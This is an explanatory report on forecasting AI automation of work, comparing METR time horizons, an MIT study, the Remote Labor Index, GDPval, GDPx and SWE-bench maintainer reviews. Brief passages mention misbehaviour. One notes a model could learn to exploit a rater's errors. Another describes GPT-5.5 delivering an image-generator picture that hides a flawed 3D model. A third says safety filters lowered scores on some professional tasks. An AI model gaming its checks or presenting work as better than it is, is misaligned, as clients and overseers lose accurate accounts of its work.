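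By the same arithmetic, a yearly gain of 0.411 would give a much longer doubling time on a steeper curve, 9.5 months on the slope of −1.08 and about a year and a half on METR's single-model slope of −2.0. On an almost flat curve, even a slight improvement would produce a very short doubling time. Mertens and colleagues warn of this and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose by between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year.

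The study finds that for better-than-average work, the doubling time is shorter, at 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, between 3.2 and 4.5 years. The paper describes progress at the higher standards as "even faster", which is true only of the doubling time.

METR's recent doubling time of 131 days implies faster progress than the MIT study's 2.7 months, even though it is longer. On a slope of −2.0, METR's rate raises success rates by about 1.7 in log-odds a year, four times the MIT figure. A success rate has to gain 4.4 in log-odds to rise from 10% to 90%, which takes about 2.6 years at METR's rate and almost 11 years at the MIT rate. Even METR's fastest estimate, a doubling every 89 days, gives 1.8 years. The time horizon would have to double about every 50 days for the rise to take a single year. METR's data look more like a crashing wave than the MIT data, but neither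 trend would raise average success rates from 10% to 90% within a year.

Neither measure translates directly into labour saved. METR (2026) points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. If a model needs a person's help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

### The projection for 2030

If success rates keep rising at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to complete most of the tasks in their data with a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030. They project rates of 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for answers better than that. The lower rates in each range are for longer tasks.

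For example, models had a 70% success rate in the third quarter of 2025 on tasks that take an hour and a half, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. If the log-odds rise by 0.411 a year for another four and a half years, they would reach 2.70 early in 2030, a success rate of 94%. Models would reach 99% in about 2034. The study likewise puts near-perfect success at the level of an average worker around 2035, with much more uncertainty.

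In April 2026, an earlier version of the study projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). Another year at 0.411 would raise that range to 86% to 97%, so most of the apparent increase in the July projection comes from projecting one year further ahead.

Mertens and colleagues consider their projection an upper bound. They expect that increasing the computing power used for training will become harder, and they see signs that algorithms may be improving more slowly. The newest model in their data is from August 2025, so the projection doesn't account for later models. It also covers only tasks that passed the initial filter. Mertens told MIT Sloan that whole occupations will not simply disappear even with very capable models, because many jobs include tasks that language models cannot do.

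### Why are the slopes so different?

METR's suite includes tasks that take a person only seconds, while the MIT study has almost none. Mertens and colleagues found that leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99, so any near-perfect performance on those tasks does little to make METR's curve steeper. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on easy tasks make its curves shallower. When it replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. By these rounded figures, the slope steepened from about −1.3 to slightly steeper than −2. Ignoring such failures would therefore widen the gap between the studies.

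Pooling the models doesn't explain the gap either. A curve fitted to good and bad models together can be shallower than the individual models' curves, but Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately, and with few exceptions the slopes were no steeper than the combined one.

Errors in the reported durations are a more serious possibility, because raters had to guess how long an invented scenario would take. Random errors flatten the curve by mixing short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by adding errors to the durations, starting from a true slope of −1.08. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

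The simulation treats the reported durations as correct, then adds errors to them. If the reports already contain errors, the true durations vary less than the reported ones, and smaller errors are enough to flatten the curve. The usual formula for this bias multiplies the true slope by the share of the variation in reported log-durations that is real. In the MIT data, the middle 80% of reported durations lie between half an hour and 25 hours. With that spread, a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27, if the errors are unrelated to the true durations.

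That seems plausible. METR found that 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a median error of about a factor of two. With errors of that size, the true MIT slope would be about −0.5. Raters on a survey platform may well make larger errors. Errors in duration could therefore explain a good part of the gap, more than the simulation suggests. If the true slope were that much steeper, the doubling time would rise from 2.7 months to about five, but the yearly gain in success rates would be the same.

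Mertens and colleagues argue that the 700-word limit would hurt answers to long tasks most and so make the curve steeper, though they note that 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway. But the limit could also flatten the curve by reducing the work that long tasks require. A rater may reasonably say that designing a nine-month training programme takes a week, when the model only has to produce a two-page outline. If the recorded time includes meetings, budgeting and revisions that the answer leaves out, a "one-week task" may be no harder for the model than one that takes an afternoon.

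Raters might also be more lenient with long answers, or too tired to check them properly. *Rising Tides*, a blog post thinkingaides wrote with AI assistance, raises this objection to an earlier version of the study but offers no evidence that raters did either. Mertens and colleagues concede that ratings of a finished answer can be a noisy measure of how well a task was done, but they don't test whether raters become more lenient as tasks get longer.

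Mertens and colleagues favour an explanation based on the kind of task. Many of METR's tasks have a definite right answer, such as finding a particular bug, and a program checks the result. A design for a training programme can take many acceptable forms, and one weak paragraph need not make it fail. In Mertens and colleagues' mathematical model, the slope depends on how quickly the number of steps that rely on earlier steps grows as tasks get longer. The slope is shallow if longer tasks mostly add separate points to cover, and steep if they add steps that build on one another.

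METR's comparison of other benchmarks fits this explanation. Success fell clearly with task length in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but only weakly with video length in tests of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video adds few steps, because the question stays the same length. The price of a freelance programming job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, and success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index does not fall with length.

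METR does not calculate a time horizon for a benchmark if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. The MIT slope is only 0.08 per doubling. By METR's rule, the length of the MIT tasks predicts their difficulty too weakly for a time horizon or the 2.7-month doubling time to mean much.

The shallow slope in the MIT data is probably also due in part to the self-contained scenarios, a limitation that Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. Each scenario asks for a written answer, and a model cannot discover days later that an early decision was wrong. METR's agents have to carry out long sequences of actions and usually have to produce something that works. These differences would explain why the slope is shallow even for computer occupations.

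Usage data also suggest that the horizon depends heavily on how people use a model. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on half of two-hour tasks. Anthropic estimated a 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours for the same model when customers used it through their own software, and about 19 hours in its chat application. Anthropic cautions that its method differs from METR's. Users also choose which tasks to give the model, and in a chat they can correct it before an early mistake ruins the rest of the work.

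The rising-tide pattern is therefore good evidence about work that someone can assign in a paragraph and get back as a short document. METR's steeper slope is the better guide to long projects in which each step depends on the last.

### Pass/fail scoring and "emergent" abilities

Researchers had a similar dispute a few years earlier about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers scored the answers could create such jumps.

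Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number and has the same chance of getting each digit right. A strict test gives credit only if all ten are correct.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but in the right-hand column the model seems to learn almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly master the task. A researcher who counted correct digits would have expected the improvement.

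Time horizons can exaggerate progress in a similar way. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes half of all 69-step tasks. If that chance falls to 0.5%, it completes half of all 138-step tasks. The horizon has doubled, but the success rate per step has only risen from 99% to 99.5%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the horizon more generally as a measure with no upper limit, calculated from an error rate that can never fall below zero.

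However, pass/fail scoring sometimes reflects how useful the work is. A bank transfer is useless if the account number has one wrong digit, so for the person making it, the ability to copy the number does arrive suddenly. Partial scores are better for forecasting when the work will become usable, while the pass rate shows when it does.

### What an average hides

A model's average success rate at a given task length may also rise smoothly while individual tasks switch suddenly from consistent failure to consistent success. GPT-5, for example, always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency when they reanalysed METR's data. In 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent and only task length mattered.

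The shape of the curve is not enough to tell whether this is happening. Some analysts, including Ord, concluded from METR's curves that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. For example, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one. If half of the tasks at every length are easy, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The curve is shallow only because the tasks are so different, and the risk appears to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third, although it never changes within any task.

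The MIT tasks range from restaurant bills to computer training, so differences of this kind could account for much of their shallow slope. Repeated attempts by the same model at the same task would help to settle this, but the MIT study has only one answer per scenario from each of five models. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, which is evidence against whole fields being automated all at once. It is weaker evidence for their claim that individual workers are less likely to be taken by surprise, because one model could fail at an accountant's main task and the next could succeed.

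## Why does progress come in small steps in some kinds of work and in jumps in others?

A model that fails at an accountant's main task may be only slightly less capable overall than a successor that does it well. How much a small improvement matters depends on features of the work, such as how quickly someone can tell a good result from a bad one and how serious a mistake would be.

### Cheap checking

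AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which requires many scored attempts at tasks. If a program can check each attempt in a second, as it often can for a short piece of code or a maths problem with a known answer, one computer can score 100,000 attempts in about 28 hours. If an expert has to read each attempt for 20 minutes, scoring the same number takes more than 16 years of full-time work. For a task such as choosing a new research direction, nobody can score an attempt until months later, if ever.

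Experts may also score the same work differently. Lee points out that goals at work often change during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

Reinforcement learning can produce a jump because a model learns little from a task it always fails. Once the model succeeds a few times in a hundred, training can strengthen whatever it did those times, and the success rate may then climb quickly.

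The gains of 2025 fit this account. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described large improvements in fields where answers are easy to verify. Since the start of the year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had risen from about 10% to 25%, tripling the odds of success. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%, increasing the odds sixfold. Companies achieved this largely without bigger training runs. Newer models have since far surpassed these scores.

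Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A program can score those tasks too, but models have to do them without external tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup. If this explains the difference, automatic scoring speeds up progress only when a company trains on similar work. Epoch AI notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), so it could easily have missed a change.

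This evidence is biased because tasks that are easy to check are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks even within computer science. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but warns that the estimate rests on easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

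### Tests of judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results on work that has no automatic check. Newsroom America describes two of the tests, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

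Even so, the models are improving at the design task. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since no design was useful. Newsroom America does not report how many designs were scored or how many people scored them, so the result is better evidence that models are weak at this task now than of how quickly they are improving.

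*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record from a similar test of philosophical judgement. It uses 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in fields such as decision theory and philosophy. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments using a detailed rubric, and others rated some of them again. Models then rated the same arguments and were scored on how closely they agreed with the human ratings. Even a flawless model would score only about 85 out of 100, because experts do not fully agree with one another. Four to six people also rated about 50 of the arguments independently, then discussed them for seven or eight hours, or roughly nine minutes per argument. Few companies could afford to have people rate and discuss 100,000 attempts in this way.

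The index combines this test with a test of logical consistency and a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen in small steps, roughly in a straight line, since late 2024. Progress is still not slow, since Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling on the argument ratings in about August 2027.

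Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of the multiple-choice questions right. Models are close to the maximum score where answers are easy to check, but well below it where experts have to judge them. This fits the argument about checking, but the multiple-choice questions may also be easier.

Work that now takes experts a lot of time to check may become easier to check. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can rate a new argument fairly accurately when given the rubric and a few human-rated arguments. If companies could train models on such ratings, they would no longer need an expert to check every attempt, and the models' judgement might improve faster. However, a model trained this way could learn to exploit the rater's errors, which would raise its scores without improving its arguments.

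### Chains of steps

Some tasks succeed only if every step goes right, so small gains in reliability on each step can produce a jump in the success rate for the whole task. If an agent has a chance r of getting each of n independent steps right, its chance of completing the task is rⁿ. For a task with 20 steps, 90% reliability per step gives a success rate of 12%. At 99% per step the success rate is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%.

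How long the jump takes depends on how fast reliability on each step improves. The table assumes that the odds of getting a step right triple every year.

| Year | Success on one step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 48% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 78% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97% |

At this pace, success on the whole task takes 2.9 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with four years for a single step. Even with thousands of steps, the rise takes about 2.8 years. A longer chain mainly delays the rise, which comes about three years later for 20 steps than for one. Someone who tests only single steps will see a model that has been good for years and be surprised when it suddenly completes whole projects. But chaining alone does not turn steady progress into a jump within a few months.

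The calculation underestimates success rates when an agent can catch and fix its errors. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, notices half of its mistakes, and has one more try at each of those, again with a 90% chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 94.5%, and it completes 32% of 20-step tasks instead of 12%. If it notices nine in ten of its mistakes, it completes 68%. An agent can therefore get much better at long tasks by learning to notice its errors, even if its first attempts don't improve.

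Errors are easier to repair in programming, because an agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong while it can still fix it. An agent that has sent a client the wrong contract can't undo that. Repair also fails if the second attempt goes wrong for the same reason as the first. This is a concern because the models in METR's data mostly either pass all their attempts at a task or fail all of them. However, an error message gives an agent information that it lacks when it starts afresh.

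Some evidence suggests that chaining matters in practice. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that AI systems could not reliably handle even relatively low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. This fits METR's view that agents have more trouble with long sequences than with single steps. But failure rates may not multiply as they do in the table, since METR's results did not follow Ord's formula, which, like the table, assumes a constant risk.

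### One missing ability

A job can also depend on a single task that AI cannot do. The economist Michael Kremer described the general problem in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others, so one badly done task can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Gans and Goldfarb's model, which Imas uses, applies this idea to the tasks within one job.

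When a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks, the last improvement is the most valuable. Take a job with five tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1. If four of them have a quality of 0.5, raising the fifth from 0.5 to 1 increases output by 0.03. If those four are already perfect, the same improvement increases output by 0.5, sixteen times as much. A model that can do the last difficult task can therefore have a large effect even if it is only slightly better than its predecessor.

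Charles Jones, another economist, makes a related argument about weak links that concerns quantity more than quality. Plenty of one input does not make up for a shortage of another. A law firm that can draft a thousand contracts an hour gains little if a partner still needs an hour to negotiate each one.

The time people still have to spend on the work limits how much AI can raise their output. If AI removes a share a of the hours behind each unit of output, one worker can produce at most 1/(1 − a) times as much as before. For example, if a market analyst needs a 40-hour week to produce one report and AI removes half of those hours, the analyst can produce at most two reports a week.

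| Share of hours removed | Hours left per report | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 10 |
| 95% | 2 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100 |

If an analyst works 40 hours a week and each report takes 40 hours, automating half of those hours raises output from one report a week to two. Automating 90% raises it to ten, and automating 95% raises it to twenty. If AI takes over the hours at a steady pace, most of the gain therefore comes at the end. The gain is smaller if the analyst has to check the AI's work. If AI removes 36 hours but checking adds six, each report takes ten hours, and output rises fourfold instead of tenfold.

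Few jobs consist mainly of one kind of task. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each. Only 2% of occupations spent more than half of their time on one category. In the other 98%, by the formula above, removing any single category would at most double a worker's output. But AI's progress in these categories is not independent, so a new model may take over several at once.

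Past machines often changed what workers did long before they replaced anyone. Freund and Mann give the example of weavers, who kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived but spent more time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms. The change can still be abrupt for an individual. In their model, a lawyer who specialises in processing documents loses income when a machine takes over that task, while a colleague who is better with clients earns more.

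The weakness of the bottleneck argument is that employers can rearrange jobs. Suppose ten assistants each spend a tenth of their time on difficult phone calls, and AI learns to do everything else. One assistant could then make all the calls, and the firm would need ten times as much work that AI can't do to keep all ten busy. People would still be needed for the calls until AI could make them, but not every job that includes some calls would be safe.

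### New tools and interfaces

Sometimes a model has the knowledge for a task but lacks the tools to do it. Until recently, an agent could operate only software that other programs could control directly, which ruled out many older accounting packages and internal company systems. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature called computer use, which let its model Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. This made every task that required an ordinary screen possible in principle on the same day. The feature was slow and made many mistakes at first, so Claude could attempt these tasks before it could do them reliably.

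Image generation had a similar effect on illustration. A language model in 2021 could describe a book cover but not draw one. During 2022, the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became available to the public, who could use them to turn typed descriptions into pictures. The same tools could produce book covers, storyboards and advertising mock-ups, because automating each of these required the same ability.

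An average score can hide this kind of opening. For example, a test might have 1,000 tasks, 200 of which require a screen. A model that completes 60% of the other 800 and none of the 200 scores 48%. If computer use lets it complete 15% of the screen tasks, its score rises only to 51%, although it can now attempt a fifth of the test that it couldn't before. The score would reach 60% once the model completed 60% of the screen tasks too.

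Trends in task length or benchmark scores are little help in predicting when tasks will open up to AI in this way, because the date depends on when a company builds and releases the tool. A forecaster can do better by listing the tasks that are closed to AI for the same reason and asking who is working on that obstacle.

### Tolerance for error

The same success rate can be high enough for one task and far too low for another. An illustrator can ask a model for ten drafts and throw nine away. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of being good enough, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will be. At 5% per draft, the chance is still 40%. Such work becomes worth handing to a model long before the model is reliable, provided that someone can recognise a good draft at a glance.

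A machine that calculates drug doses without anyone checking them has to be very reliable before it is worth using. Suppose, for illustration, that it saves $1 per prescription and that a wrong dose causes $10,000 of harm on average. It does more good than harm only if it gets fewer than about one in 10,000 doses wrong. If its odds of being right triple every year, it takes more than six years to get from 90% accuracy to that level. The machine improves steadily throughout those years, but it goes from unacceptable to acceptable within a short period. A hospital could use it much earlier if a pharmacist checked every dose, but the checking would use up some of the time the machine saves.

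*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that a small increase in a benchmark score can mean a large gain in capability, or the opposite, and that any success rate above zero would be transformative for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs. That holds only if people can find the breakthrough among the failures. A model that proves one conjecture in a hundred is extremely useful when a program can check the proofs, but a model that finds one good medicine in a hundred is much less useful if each candidate needs its own clinical trial.

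METR's time horizons provide little evidence about work where mistakes have serious consequences. METR says, in a list of differences between its tasks and real ones that Witkin quotes, that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, few involve a limited resource, and none require the agent to deal with other agents. An agent could have a 12-hour horizon on such tasks and a much shorter one in a job where a single mistake does serious damage.

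### Which tasks are likely to jump?

If these arguments are right, matching a company's bank statements to its books is a good candidate for a jump. A program can check whether the totals agree, one wrong entry spoils the result, and an agent that can open the accounting software may already have most of the other skills it needs. Models will probably improve gradually at writing a chairman's letter to shareholders, because readers will disagree about its quality, a dull paragraph doesn't ruin it, and an editor can improve a mediocre draft.

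Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more than others. The idea that progress speeds up where work is easy to check has the most support, since progress sped up in programming and mathematics while scores for conceptual reasoning rose in a straight line. But companies chose to concentrate on programming and mathematics, and nobody has separated the effect of that choice from the effect of checking. The arithmetic of chained steps holds if steps fail independently, but they may not. The O-ring and weak-link arguments come from economic theory and fit the history of earlier machines. People chose the examples of new tools afterwards, because those tools had turned out to matter.

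Records from AI companies also show that agents' success depends on more than how easily their work can be checked. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training but only 35% of those that involve launching it. The rate is lowest, at 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models for users, although programmers can test much of that code automatically. These tasks may differ in length and difficulty, and easy checking should affect how fast agents improve more than how good they are at a given time. Still, a forecaster who ranked the three tasks only by how easily a program can check them would probably not have put the code last.

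A proper test of these arguments would sort tasks by these features in advance, give each new model several attempts at every task, and record whether success rates jumped where predicted. Mertens and colleagues' slopes by job family can't replace this test, because each family mixes tasks that are easy to check with others that are not. The test would also be hardest to run on hard-to-verify tasks, where the answer is most uncertain. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

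## How well do AI systems do paid professional and creative work?

Most paid work has some parts that a program can check and others that only a client or colleague can judge. A program can confirm that an advert for a tree surgeon lasts 60 seconds, but a person has to judge whether it makes the tree surgeon look trustworthy. Researchers who test AI on such work therefore ask people to compare its output with a professional's work on the same assignment.

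### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on whole freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought finished work from freelancers, most of whom they found through the online marketplace Upwork. Each of the 240 projects consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the work the professional delivered. The projects include 3D models, animations, floor plans, sound effects, browser games and data dashboards. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

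An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority votes yes. The evaluators know which version is the professional's, so they might be harder on the AI. But they agreed with one another 94% of the time, and many of the early failures were obvious. Some agents delivered corrupt or empty files, and others made eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes.

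When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The freelancers had earned $1,720 for those projects, out of almost $144,000 for the whole set. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for newer models. The last column of the table below gives the rates as numbers of projects.

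| Model | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at release) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |

Some press reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the model's projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. In July 2026, Fable 5 still led the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which had no results for later models.

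The 15.8% rate covers only some kinds of freelance work. The researchers left out content writing because they thought AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the rate lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. They also left out work that requires talking to clients or belonging to a team, which probably makes it higher.

### A ring and a bathroom

One client wanted an engagement ring design changed from an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, to a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. The client asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier AI models and looked convincing at first sight, but up close, the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded shape that no professional jeweller would deliver.

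Another client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment. The client wanted a clean plan with dimensions, six furniture layouts and three designs for the bathroom, each with pictures from several angles. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had used an image generator rather than rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 produced the best plan and the most detailed model of the three AI systems, but the Center for AI Safety concluded that no client would accept its version as finished work either.

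### An automated judge

An evaluator who looks only at the bathroom picture will pass GPT-5.5's work. To notice the problem, the evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around inside it. Today's agents use this kind of software poorly, so they are bad at both designing and evaluating this work.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions in real applications. It adjusted the judge until the average of its verdicts on four older models matched the human judges' average of about 3%, then used it on two newer models.

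| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. Its ratings showed a sixfold improvement from the older models to Opus 4.8, but the real improvement was 2.5-fold. An AI judge that is accurate for today's models can still exaggerate the trend, because newer models make mistakes that are harder to see.

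### Do longer projects fail more often?

Success falls steeply as tasks get longer on METR's programming tasks, but not on the Remote Labor Index, where it rises slightly for some models. The Center for AI Safety gives examples of why. A musician can transcribe a short recording fairly quickly, but current models can't. An illustration may take a person many hours and a model a few minutes.

The evidence that success does not vary with project length is weaker than 240 projects would suggest, because even Fable 5 completed only about 38 of them. Freelancers' times are also missing for 16% of the projects. A rough calculation from the published spread of project lengths puts the standard error of Fable 5's success–duration slope at about 0.3. A flat result therefore rules out slopes as steep as METR's, but not the slope of −0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks.

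This result means that forecasters cannot predict when AI will be able to do a 29-hour design project by looking up 29 hours on METR's trend line. Forecasts for this kind of work have to start from the automation rate instead.

### GDPval

Results on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval are much more favourable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

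For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect, since models have recognisable habits and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI made the benchmark, but its own GPT-5 scored lower than Claude, so the benchmark doesn't seem to favour OpenAI's models.

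According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the share of wins and ties for OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in the year before the launch. That is a gain of 1.6 in log-odds, close to the yearly gain implied by METR's time horizons. The best model's share has since reached roughly 74%.

OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster can't tell from this gap how often either model matches a professional.

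GDPval's rates also depend on how much experts disagree. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. Suppose this is because each verdict has an 18% chance of being wrong at random. A model that really matches professionals on 20% of tasks would then appear to do so on 31%, and one that really matches them on 87% would appear to do so on about 74%. Random errors like these pull scores towards 50%.

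### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

GDPval's shorter tasks are unlikely to be the main reason its scores are higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, because success on that index doesn't depend much on task length.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model complete instructions, which can explain why they are easier than a job, where an employee often has to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues left some of the context out of GDPval's prompts, the model did worse. Context is also a common explanation for why the Remote Labor Index is so much harder than GDPval, but it can't account for that difference, because the Remote Labor Index researchers removed or repaired any project that required outside information.

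The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks mainly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce largely by writing text and code. The Remote Labor Index excludes most writing and includes many projects in video, 3D modelling and architecture. For these, an agent has to operate visual software and check the result by eye. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work.

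Freelance projects also tend to have many parts that must all be usable, so small error rates add up, as in a chain of steps. This may explain some of the gap, but if it were the main cause, longer projects should fail more often than short ones, because they usually have more parts.

A newer benchmark, GDPx, tests how well agents perform when they have to find the context themselves. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published it on 2 November 2026. The agent works in a simulated workplace for up to eight hours. In a finance task that Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files.

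The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work, according to Tamindir's Turkish-language report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). All models scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Models do well in both fields when someone gives them the right documents.

GDPx also differs from GDPval in ways other than searching for context. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in some fields, including cybersecurity and biology. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, which gives them a commercial reason to show what models still can't do. A score of zero for every model also doesn't show how close any of them came to succeeding.

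### Code that passes the tests

Automatic checks work better in programming than in any other field, but even there they miss much of what an employer wants. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model passes a problem if its code change passes automatic tests. In real projects, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it (add it to the official version).

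METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scores AI models relative to this 68% baseline, so a model whose changes pass review 34% of the time gets a score of 50%.

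Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't solve the problem. Across all attempts, including those that failed the tests, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automatic tests.

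The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. But the comparison also favors the models, because METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though a good change would include them.

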